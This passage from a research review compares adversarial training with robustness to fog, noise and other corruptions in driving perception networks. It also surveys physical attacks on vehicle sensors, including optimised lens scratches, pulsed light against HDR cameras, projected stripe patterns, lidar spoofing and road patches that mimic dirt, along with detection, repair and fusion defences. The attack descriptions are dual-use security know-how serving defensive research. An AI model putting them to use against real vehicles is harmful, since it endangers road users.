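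The choice of norm mattered less. Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave an average of 83.4%, only slightly better than their best ℓ∞ result. The dataset made a bigger difference. On ImageNet-100, which contains larger photographs from 100 of ImageNet's categories, ℓ2 training raised the average only from 47.5% to 48.4%, even though they had again searched for the best budget. Budget and dataset therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. The two groups used different network designs and training settings, and their averages cover slightly different corruptions.

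Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 training improved accuracy in all four categories of corruption. Their results for the individual corruptions confirm this for noise, blur and digital changes, but not for weather. When these results are averaged by category, accuracy rises from 52.9% to 81.6% for noise, from 74.8% to 83.2% for blur and from 79.2% to 82.6% for digital changes. For weather, it falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because gains in snow and frost don't quite make up for losses in fog and at altered brightness.

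The same calculation gives larger losses for the other two groups. The table compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Its weather column averages the results for snow, frost, fog and brightness, except that Ford and colleagues give no result for frost.

| Study and images | Network | All corruptions | Weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 76.3% → 80.9% | 89.2% → 80.8% | 90.4% → 72.7% |
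| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 39.2% → 29.1% | 46.1% → 26.7% | 45.8% → 5.8% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 45.0% → 35.0% | 50.7% → 36.5% | 49.1% → 4.6% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 74.6% → 83.4% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 88.5% → 77.5% |

Accuracy in weather conditions fell in every row, including the two where the overall average rose. The average gains came from noise, blur and pixelation, so they don't show that protection against attacks also protects a car in bad weather.

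Even where adversarial training helps, attacks and natural disturbances need different settings. The best ℓ∞ budget for corruptions was an eighth of the usual attack budget. The best ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for impulse noise and 0.05 for frost, while for fog it was best not to use adversarial training at all. No single budget suits all of these conditions, and a budget large enough to resist serious attacks may remove the benefit in everyday conditions.

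### Why fog is different

The fog formula x′ = tx + (1 − t)A gives a first clue. Fog changes a pixel by

x′ − x = (1 − t)(A − x)

If the fog is equally bright everywhere, it adds a uniform shift in brightness and a faint negative of the picture. The negative partly cancels the picture, which is why fog looks pale and flat. The negative is strongest where the picture has strong patterns, which in most photographs are broad ones, such as a bright sky above a dark road.

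Fourier analysis makes this more precise by splitting an image into patterns of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies, because these contain most of a photograph's contrast. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so most of it is fine-grained. Blur removes fine detail. Rusak and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues used this kind of analysis to link the frequencies of common corruptions to the robustness of networks trained in different ways.

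One plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint differences and rely on strong contrasts. This helps with noise and blur, where fine detail is unreliable or missing, but does harm in fog, where only faint differences remain.

This could affect how a network recognises a stop sign, for example. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, erasing a difference of up to 16/255, or about 0.063. A network that withstands such attacks can't depend on differences that small. Suppose that in clear air the white letters differ from the red background by 0.6 in one of the colour values. If only a tenth of the sign's light gets through the fog (t = 0.1), the difference shrinks to 0.06, and the network has to read the sign from a contrast it was trained to ignore. For a sign 25 metres away, this would take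 very dense fog, with visibility of about 33 metres. In thinner fog, the contrast shrinks by the same amount at a greater distance, so the car would recognise the sign later.

The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. In the experiments by Kireev and colleagues, accuracy in fog dropped steadily as the ℓ2 budget grew, from 88.5% without adversarial training to 77.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 54.1% at 1. Accuracy followed the same trend under reduced contrast, which affects an image much as fog does, but not in snow, which adds many small flakes. The explanation is incomplete, however, because accuracy in fog already fell to 80.8% at a budget of 0.05, which is too small to erase a visible contrast across more than a few pixels.

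Some methods avoid most of the loss in accuracy. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that passes attacked and unaltered images through separate normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. It kept 88.2% accuracy in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, but still lost about eight percentage points at reduced contrast. Rusak and colleagues combined training on random noise with training on images repainted in random artistic styles, which encourages a network to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. This raised accuracy in fog on ImageNet-C from 46% to 57%.

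Methods designed for natural disturbances also did better on average. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of differently altered copies of an image, without searching for harmful changes. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, its stronger version reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, five points more than ℓ2 adversarial training, and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a form of adversarial training raised the result to 89.6%. On ImageNet-100, the same combination reached 61.1%, compared with 59.3% for AugMix alone. Adversarial training can therefore add some protection against natural disturbances, but in these tests most of the improvement came from AugMix.

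The networks' confidence also matters in a car, because other parts of the system may use it to decide whether to trust a detection. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, ordinary networks had an average calibration error of 16.6% and were generally overconfident. Kireev and colleagues reduced this error to 10.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, the error fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and ℓ∞ training made calibration worse.

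### Stop signs and the car ahead

These experiments used photographs of single objects, but a car has to do more than classify images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on two driving tasks. In one, the widely used detector YOLOv8 had to find stop signs. In the other, the neural network of OpenPilot, a commercially available level 2 driver assistance system, had to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images.

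Chen and colleagues used Gaussian noise as the only random disturbance and did not test fog or any other weather. Two of their three attacks follow the gradient as described above. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and Auto-PGD takes many. The third, RP2, computes patterns for the surface of a sign that are meant to work from different distances and angles and in different light, as real stickers would have to. The team retrained YOLOv8 on images from one of these four sources at a time, or on a mixture of all four, and tested it on the others.

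The table gives detection accuracy for stop signs as mAP50, in per cent. This measure rises when the detector finds more signs and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the sign closely enough.

| Retrained on | Tested on noise | Tested on FGSM | Tested on Auto-PGD | Tested on RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Noise | – | 89.3 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
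| FGSM | 94.5 | – | 95.1 | 87.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.9 | 85.6 | – | 85.6 |
| RP2 | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | – |
| All four | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

Training on either of the gradient attacks greatly improved detection in random noise, as the results of Ford and colleagues would suggest. After training on RP2, however, accuracy in noise fell from 70.5% to 55.1%, and accuracy under FGSM fell even further. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network had adapted too closely to one kind of pattern. RP2 resembles a sticker on a real sign more than the other attacks do, so training on the most realistic attack made the detector worse in noise.

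No form of retraining in the table raised mAP50 for signs with RP2 patterns. The retrained networks found slightly more of these signs than the original did, but their overall detection accuracy was lower. This fits other evidence that protection doesn't carry over easily even from one attack to another. Rusak and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, for a simple classification task, robustness to ℓ∞ changes does not extend to rotated or shifted images, or vice versa.

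The figures warrant caution. Auto-PGD is normally much stronger than random noise, but it did far less damage to the original detector. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had little effect because the detector only had to look for one kind of object. Good results against such a weak version of the attack are weak evidence of robustness to stronger ones. Each retraining on a single source also used only 416 images of stop signs. The researchers seem to have tested the retrained networks on images prepared in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would compute new changes for the retrained network.

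Retraining also made some distance estimates worse. Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 metres when the car ahead was less than 20 metres away, and training on all four sources reduced this to 5.84 metres. But when the car ahead was 60 to 80 metres away and the image contained only random noise, the retrained network had an average error of −43.04 metres, compared with 0.14 metres for the original network. A negative error means that the network places the car too close, so an automated vehicle could brake hard on an open road because of a little sensor noise.

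Chen and colleagues explain this as a side effect of a defence that concentrates on short distances. That can't be the whole reason, because the same network's average errors at 60 to 80 metres were below 1.5 metres under the three attacks. A test that covered only attacks would have missed the problem.

### An altered sign in bad weather

Chen and colleagues tested each disturbance separately. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combined weather with obstructed and altered signs but did not test adversarial training. Its five detectors, including YOLOv8, were all trained on the same general collection of photographs, so the results show how ordinary networks react when both kinds of disturbance occur together.

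The researchers tested mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They first ran 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to one that was very hard to make out. A second series of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more ways to obscure or alter the sign, including bushes, a pole, a pedestrian, graffiti and a printed adversarial patch.

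To pass, the detectors together had to reach an average confidence of at least 0.75 while the car could still stop comfortably. The researchers calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f describes the grip of the road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at this speed needs 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

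Fog and darkness had the greatest effect on the detectors. YOLOv8's confidence dropped as the fog became denser, whether or not anything obstructed the sign, and obstructions delayed recognition until the car was closer. Its results varied most in dense fog at night. Performance was worse when bad weather was combined with a spoiled sign. As in the simulations, perception got worse in difficult conditions during a smaller number of drives with a real car.

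These tests may understate the danger in rain. The researchers used a stopping distance of 25.55 metres in all the simulated scenarios, which is right for a dry road. On the wet road in their example, the car would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away, and they found that detectors are less reliable at greater distances. A detector can therefore pass the test in heavy rain and still recognise the sign too late.

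The study shows how safety and security tests can share a simulator, a route and a pass mark. The same criterion works for a bush and an adversarial patch because the car has to stop in either case. The researchers took the graffiti and patches from earlier publications and did not design new ones for these five detectors or for fog, so the results show how the detectors cope with known attacks, not what a determined attacker could achieve.

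### Training on natural disturbances

Even if adversarial training doesn't reliably protect against weather, training on natural disturbances might protect against attacks. The best evidence comes from training on random noise. Rusak and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to half of the images while training a ResNet-50. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Without the three noise corruptions, which resemble the training too closely for a fair test, the average still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so the method lost less of it than the adversarial training they tested, and it was also more effective against corruptions.

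Training with noise also helped a little against attacks. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 0.001, the noise-trained network classified 28.1% of images correctly, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one. However, 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step in a normal digital image, and attacks are usually allowed changes about 31 times larger. With changes that large, the noise-trained network in the PRBench comparison on CIFAR-10 classified almost no images correctly.

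Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network, a noise generator, to produce random noise that degraded the classifier's performance as much as possible, while the classifier learned to withstand it. This works like adversarial training, except that the generator chooses only a probability distribution, from which the individual noise values are drawn at random. The generator also had to treat every pixel independently. The classifier became much more robust to random noise. The typical length of Gaussian noise needed to make it fail rose from 39.0 to 136.7, compared with 74.8 after ordinary noise training. Against the attack with a budget of 0.001, however, it reached just 28.6%, practically the same as after ordinary noise training.

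An attacker's advantage therefore lies in coordinating the changes to many pixels and matching them to one particular image, which the generator could not do, rather than in using a more harmful kind of noise. A second version of the generator could coordinate groups of three by three pixels. That made its noise look more like snow, and the classifier's accuracy in simulated snow rose to 39%, compared with 36% for the first version and 33% for an ordinary network.

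The driving tests by Chen and colleagues seem more favourable to noise training. When the car ahead was less than 20 metres away, retraining on noisy images reduced OpenPilot's average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 7.43 metres, compared with 16.83 metres after training on FGSM. But between 20 and 40 metres, noise training only reduced the error from 8.43 to 6.83 metres. If the attack images were computed for the original network, some of the gain at short range may have occurred just because the network had changed. An attacker could then restore the effect by computing new images for the retrained network.

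Neither group trained a network on fog or snow and then attacked it. Weather training would probably protect even less than noise training. Gaussian noise exposes the network to small changes in all directions over many training images, whereas standard simulated fog varies only in density and brightness. A network could learn to handle every combination of the two without being exposed to anything like the changes an attacker can make by setting every colour value separately.

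## Detecting, cleaning and repairing disturbed sensor input

Developers can also deal with the disturbance without changing the network. They can clean the sensor, add software that raises an alarm when the input looks wrong, or try to reconstruct what the sensor should have recorded. These measures seem better suited than adversarial training to handling both weather and attacks, because mud and tape block a lens in the same way. But each measure assumes something about the disturbance, and an attacker can look for a disturbance that violates that assumption.

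### Dirt, stickers and scratches

Mud on a camera lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. A soiling detector can therefore compare images over several seconds and mark areas that remain blurred or dark while the car is driving. The car can then spray the lens and compare again. The same comparison can find tape and stickers, because they also stay in one place. However, washing usually removes mud, salt and insects but not tape. If a mark remains after washing, the car still has evidence that the camera is unreliable, whether the mark is accidental or deliberate.

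Some damage doesn't show up in such a comparison. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines small scratches on a lens or its protective cover that look like ordinary wear. When headlights or a bright reflection shine through a scratch, they create a streak of light in the image. If the light comes from another vehicle, the streak moves with that vehicle, so a search for stationary marks will probably miss it. Without such a light, there is almost nothing to detect. When the other vehicle's lights were off, a scratched cover changed the estimated distance by an average of 0.1% for one network and 1.6% for another.

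He et al. used a computer to choose lens scratches that would mislead networks that estimate distance from a single camera. They first simulated the scratches on recorded drives from nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. At night, the best scratches for a network called md4all made vehicles appear 32% closer or 23% farther away, whereas random scratches changed the estimate by an average of 3%. For MonoDepth2, another network, the largest shift was 29%, compared with 8% for random scratches. An engineer who tested only ordinary worn lenses would therefore greatly underestimate how much a deliberate scratch can distort the distance estimate. However, the averages may make ordinary wear look more harmless than it is, because scratches that shift the estimate in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average.

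The effect also occurred with real acrylic and glass covers. In one daytime test, a car about 20 metres away appeared to be about 26 metres away. He and colleagues have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where the greater distance between scratch and lens would change the streak.

The researchers tried three kinds of defence against the lens scratches, and none of them stopped the attack. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Adversarial training failed once the researchers computed new scratches for the retrained network. They conclude that a car probably needs to inspect the lens instead of the images. They did not build such an inspection, but it would be a good candidate for a defence that serves both security and safety, since it would also find accidental damage.

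### Sun glare and pulsed light

Low sun or bright headlights can push pixels to their maximum value, so they no longer record differences in brightness. When He and colleagues tested a car with its high beams on, the detection network missed the car in every frame, whether the cover was clean or scratched.

Attackers can use strong light too. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces how sensor attacks affect vehicle behaviour, describes how a distorted image leads to a wrong distance, then to a planning error, and finally to braking or drifting. But according to *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), an attacker with an LED has to be within a few metres of the camera and work in the dark. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which researchers instead used a round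 mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read it as 80.

Cameras counter glare by adjusting their exposure. This works only if the light changes slowly enough for the camera to keep up, as it usually does when a car leaves a tunnel. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack with repeated bursts of light, each of which forces the camera to adjust again. Each adjustment typically takes one to six seconds, during which the vehicle cannot detect objects. The attack worked only at distances between 50 centimetres and two metres.

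Many cameras also take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one picture, using short exposures to preserve detail in bright areas and long ones to preserve it in shadow. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. Flickering LED lamps can break this assumption by accident. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke it deliberately by shining pulsed light at eight cameras.

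The results varied by camera. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light. On a Wyze security camera, steady light brightened the picture, but pulsed light made it slightly darker than with no added light. It also switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none with steady or irregularly flashing light. Other cameras produced brighter pictures. Some frames from a camera without HDR were also considerably darker, so merging exposures cannot explain every effect.

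Domeke and colleagues then tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, placing the light source three metres in front of the camera. Without the light, OpenPilot's display showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way. Under pulsed light, it showed neither. In 23% of the frames, the part of the image that contained a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The part that contained a pedestrian became much brighter. These tests don't show whether a moving car would have driven differently. In tests with two of the other cameras, the effect weakened with distance and in brighter surroundings.

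The team's proposed defence compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and discards any exposure that deviates too much. In simulated night scenes, it found the disturbed exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. However, the team disturbed only the longest of the three exposures each time, and it warns that sudden, harmless changes in light may also trigger the check. The unoptimised software added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second.

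Some newer HDR sensors could avoid the problem altogether because they capture bright and dark areas at the same time, leaving no gap between exposures that an attacker could exploit with a pulse. Domeke and colleagues don't expect their attack to work on such sensors, although they haven't tested any. Several of these sensors were designed to reduce LED flicker, so if they are right, a design that reduces flicker also blocks the attack.

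### Fences and projected stripes

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

z = fb / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the space between the two cameras in metres, and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and b = 0.2, a shift of 10 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away.

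This assumes that the software finds the right match. Suppose the object is a fence with a slat every 10 centimetres. At 20 metres, the slats are 5 pixels apart in the image, and they all look alike. The software may therefore match a slat with its neighbour and measure a shift of 15 or 5 pixels. The fence then appears to be 13 or 40 metres away.

In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi describes how an attacker can exploit the same ambiguity. Her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the weakness in conventional matching software and in neural networks, and with several sensors. Because ordinary fences can have the same effect, Rampazzi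 calls it "a safety problem" that doesn't depend on a sophisticated attacker.

Her team developed a change to conventional software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from selecting a wrong match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns, rather than simply training them on more examples of stripes. This is the clearest example of a shared defence among these pairs, because the fence and the projection cause an error in exactly the same way and the remedy addresses that cause. The university has not yet published figures on how well the defence works; the team will present the study in November 2026.

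Even a perfect remedy of this kind can only detect that three distances fit equally well; it can't determine which one is right. An attacker might therefore still use stripes to deprive the car of a distance estimate, even if he can no longer choose a false one. The remedy also doesn't help when the mismatch has another cause. When researchers scratched one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera, it reported a surface 2 metres ahead that was actually 21 metres away.

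### Heat, fog and false echoes

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit. A pedestrian usually stands out because people are warmer than the road, but on a hot afternoon the asphalt can be just as warm, and the outline fades. An attacker can alter the contrast by placing something warm or cold in view. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern resembling a QR code that hid pedestrians from infrared detectors at various viewing angles, in both computer and physical tests. They also mention a patch whose shape fooled visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time.

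Software can amplify small temperature differences, which helps when everything in the scene is similarly warm. This relies on the differences being genuine. If someone has added a misleading pattern, amplification may make it stand out more.

Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to come back. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Fog droplets reflect some of the light before it reaches the object, and the sensor may record points where there is only air. An attacker can also produce false points by sending their own pulses to the sensor. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* simulates such signals and explains that they can make a car detect an object that isn't there.

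A filter against fog can remove weak, scattered points, but it would leave strong false echoes in place if an attacker arranged them like the back of a car. To defend against attackers, a lidar can vary the timing of its pulses in a secret pattern and reject many pulses from outside because they don't fit. This doesn't remove echoes from fog, which fit the pattern because they are reflections of the lidar's own pulses. Neither defence would help against the 3D-printed objects that Gupta and Passerone describe, which lidar software mistook for vehicles, because those echoes came from real, solid objects.

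### Three disturbances in a driving simulator

Tests on single images don't show how quickly errors add up on the road. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two complete driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning each steering error affected what the cameras recorded next.

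The researchers disturbed only the cameras, in three ways. They simulated an attack in which sound waves disrupt a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. They added coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can produce. They also inserted faint traces of nonexistent objects, called ghost objects, by changing pixel values within a small limit.

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. Without disturbances, Transfuser scored 100, while Interfuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The table gives the scores for blur and for the strongest settings of the other two disturbances.

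| System and disturbance | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |

Blur did the most damage when it affected every frame, and steadily less as it affected fewer frames. The other results are erratic. Interfuser even scored higher with interference in every 11th frame than with none. Each score appears to come from a single drive, and a score of 36 on a completed route means two collisions with other vehicles, so one unlucky encounter can change the result greatly. The table is good evidence that brief disturbances can cause crashes, but it doesn't reliably show which disturbance is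 worse.

The blur results also matter for safety, because a wet lens or strong vibration could blur the pictures in a similar way to the simulator's filter. The study did not compare this filter with natural blur, so it doesn't show how much rain would have the same effect.

Sahu and colleagues also developed a detector that compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. In normal driving, the three views match where they overlap, and little changes within a twentieth of a second. The detector is a small neural network trained on 11,210 labelled examples to distinguish clean input from each of the three attacks. In a test on a different route, it classified all 4,450 samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones. It takes only 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

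However, it was tested only on the three attacks included in its training data. The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which learns what normal pictures look like and flags anything unusual. In principle, this suits both weather and attacks because nobody has to list the disturbances in advance. It recognised the blurred pictures but could not reliably distinguish pictures with ghost objects or interference from clean driving scenes, and its overall accuracy was about 40%.

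Consistency checks may also be poorly suited to slow changes in the weather. Fog affects all three cameras in much the same way and hardly changes from one frame to the next, so the images can remain fully consistent with one another while they all get worse.

### One false alarm every 17 minutes

A detector that checks every frame needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1 in 10,000 frames produces a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If each alarm made the car slow down or stop, few people would want to ride in it, and it could endanger the traffic behind.

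The test by Sahu and colleagues can't establish even that rate. If the true rate were 1 in 600, 1,780 independent clean samples would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarm. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about once a minute. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 clean samples without a false alarm.

A detector with a given false alarm rate could be mediocre at warning of dirt and useless at warning of attacks, if attacks are much rarer. Suppose that each car is driven 300 hours a year and its detector raises a false alarm every 1,000 seconds, or 1,080 times a year. If dirt or glare seriously disturbs the car's cameras 50 times a year, there are about 22 false alarms for every real disturbance. If attackers target one car in 10,000 once a year, there are almost 11 million false alarms for every attack.

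Safety and security engineers may disagree on what counts as a false alarm. If rain blurs the camera image and a detector reports an attack, the alarm wastes the security team's time, but it is justified for passenger safety because the camera is unreliable. A general alarm for bad input can serve both safety and security, as long as nobody treats it as proof of an attack.

One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only when the detector raises an alarm in two consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per frame would fall to 1 in 100 million, or roughly one false alarm in 2,800 hours of driving. But they are rarely independent, because low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. The rule also works only for disturbances that last, such as mud. An attacker who disturbs only every 11th frame never causes two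 alarms in a row, and disturbing that few frames was enough to reduce Transfuser's score to 36.

### Repairing the view from memory

A car still has to navigate after an alarm signals that its sensor input is bad. *RESBev* proposes repairing the information instead of raising an alarm. It applies to systems that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings from above. The repair takes place inside the network, on the features used to generate the map, before the areas containing vehicles are identified.

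The method has two steps. A predictor takes the repaired features from the previous moment and the car's own movement, and calculates what the features should be now. A second component then searches the disturbed current features for information that fits this prediction. In simplified form,

repaired = predicted + α · (matching information from the cameras)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to reduce α when the cameras are badly disturbed, so that it relies more on the prediction.

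The researchers trained the method on simulated fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. They then tested it on these and on five disturbances not used in training, including snow and a third attack (C&W). The table shows results for two bird's-eye-view systems, BEVFormer and the simpler LSS. The score is the area where the predicted and real vehicles overlap, as a percentage of the total area that either covers.

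| Disturbance | In training | BEVFormer alone | BEVFormer repaired | LSS alone | LSS repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fog | Yes | 25.3 | 38.9 | 9.9 | 28.4 |
| PGD attack | Yes | 18.7 | 38.9 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| Snow | No | 28.1 | 38.9 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| Some cameras black | No | 27.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 | 28.3 |
| C&W attack | No | 17.6 | 39.7 | 8.8 | 30.8 |

Of the results discussed so far, this one most strongly supports a common defence. A single method, trained once, improved the map under both natural disturbances and attacks, including kinds it was not trained on. It slowed BEVFormer only from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second.

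The repaired scores, however, differ little. BEVFormer scored 39.0 after repair in the lightest snow and 38.9 in the heaviest, although without repair its score fell from 32.9 to 24.4. With four of its six cameras black, it scored 39.6 after repair. This suggests that most of the repaired map comes from memory. A separate test supports this, as the researchers still achieved almost four-fifths of the improvement when they used only the predictor and ignored the current pictures.

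Memory works well for vehicles that were already in view, but *RESBev* acknowledges that its predictor cannot foresee sudden events, such as a car unexpectedly driving into the scene. If most of the cameras are black, such a car may not appear on the map at all. Missing it hardly changes the average score, because most vehicles in a typical scene were there a moment earlier. The score also counts only vehicles, so failing to detect a child who runs into the road would not lower it. The repair may work equally well against snow and attacks partly because it ignores much of what the cameras record in either case.

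The attacks in the test were also fairly weak. The PGD attack could change each colour value by at most 4/255, half the usual limit. More importantly, *RESBev* reports no attack designed to get past the repair. An attacker who knew the method could look for changes close enough to the prediction for the second component to accept.

### Attackers who know the defence

The detection rates above come from particular collections of disturbances. If a collection is representative, a detector that catches 99.9% of its pictures with dirt or glare should do about as well on the road, because dirt and glare occur independently of the detector's weaknesses.

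An adaptive attacker solves a different problem. Let f be the perception network, L its loss, g(x′) the detector's suspicion score for an altered picture x′, and τ the level at which it raises an alarm. The attacker looks for

max L(f(x′), y), where g(x′) < τ

with x′ limited to the changes he can actually make and y as the right answer. The condition g(x′) < τ excludes everything that the detector would catch. The 99.9% therefore says nothing about his chances. What matters is whether any harmful picture remains among those he can produce, and once he has found one, he can use it against every car with the same software.

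Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who didn't know about their detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would be difficult because it would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals in noisy surroundings. This argument is reasonable for those two attacks but less convincing for ghost objects, which they added directly to the digital images. The scratches also show that crude physical means can be enough. An attacker can't adjust a scratch after making it, yet He and colleagues overcame adversarial training by calculating a new scratch beforehand.

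Attackers can also make a disturbance look natural. Gupta and Passerone describe the "dirty road" patch that Sato and others developed in 2021 to attack automated lane centring, a level 2 function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The patch imitates ordinary dirt and wear on the road. It makes the system detect the lane too far to the left, so the car steers left. Other researchers have designed posters that blend into the road surface but cause software to detect objects that do not exist.

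A detector that searches for suspicious surfaces can't handle this well, because it will miss the patch if it tolerates stains and raise alarms on many ordinary roads if it doesn't. As with the "Eating Animals" sticker, the camera image may not show whether a dark streak came from an accident, such as leaking oil, or from an attacker.

The car can instead check for the effect, for example by comparing the detected lane with its position a moment earlier. This works regardless of the cause, so it can catch an accidental oil stain as well as an attacker's patch. But the check needs a tolerance, and an attacker can stay within it. If the check allows the detected lane to move sideways by 10 centimetres from one frame to the next, then at ten frames a second the lane can move a metre in one second without an alarm, which may be enough to take the car over the line. A smaller tolerance would slow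 the drift, but it would also cause more false alarms at roadworks, where lanes really shift.

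## Redundant sensors and the assumption that they fail independently

Most highly automated cars carry several kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, so few disturbances affect all of them in the same way. For example, a camera image may not show whether a dark streak on the road is oil or an attacker's patch, but lidar would at least show that it is flat. Engineers often recommend combining different sensors as a defence against both bad weather and attacks. How much this helps depends on how often a single cause disables more than one sensor.

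### What each sensor contributes

Sensor fusion is useful because the sensors have different strengths. A camera captures colour, text and fine detail, but it needs light and can only estimate distances indirectly. Lidar measures distances precisely and supplies its own light. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast objects are moving, but its picture is much coarser. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how each of them fails. In broad terms, the conditions on the road have these effects:

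| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses detail | Works normally | Works normally |
| Fog | Objects fade | Weaker echoes, false points | Little effect |
| Rain and snow | Drops and flakes hide objects | Weaker echoes, false points | Somewhat weaker echoes |
| Water or dirt on the sensor | Blurred or blocked view | Weaker or missing echoes | Weaker echoes |

Radar can report objects that don't exist when its waves bounce off walls or other vehicles on the way back, and this weakness has little to do with weather.

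Camera and lidar complement each other well at night but poorly in fog. By the fog formula used earlier, about 47% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera when visibility is 200 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo has only 22% of its normal strength. If visibility drops to 100 metres, the figures fall to 22% and 5%. These figures are calculated, not measured. Possenti and colleagues use the same round-trip rule to simulate lidar in fog, and they warn that it only sets the severity of the disturbance and doesn't predict a real lidar's detection range.

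In early fusion, one network searches the sensors' combined data for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the resulting lists, for example by matching overlapping boxes.

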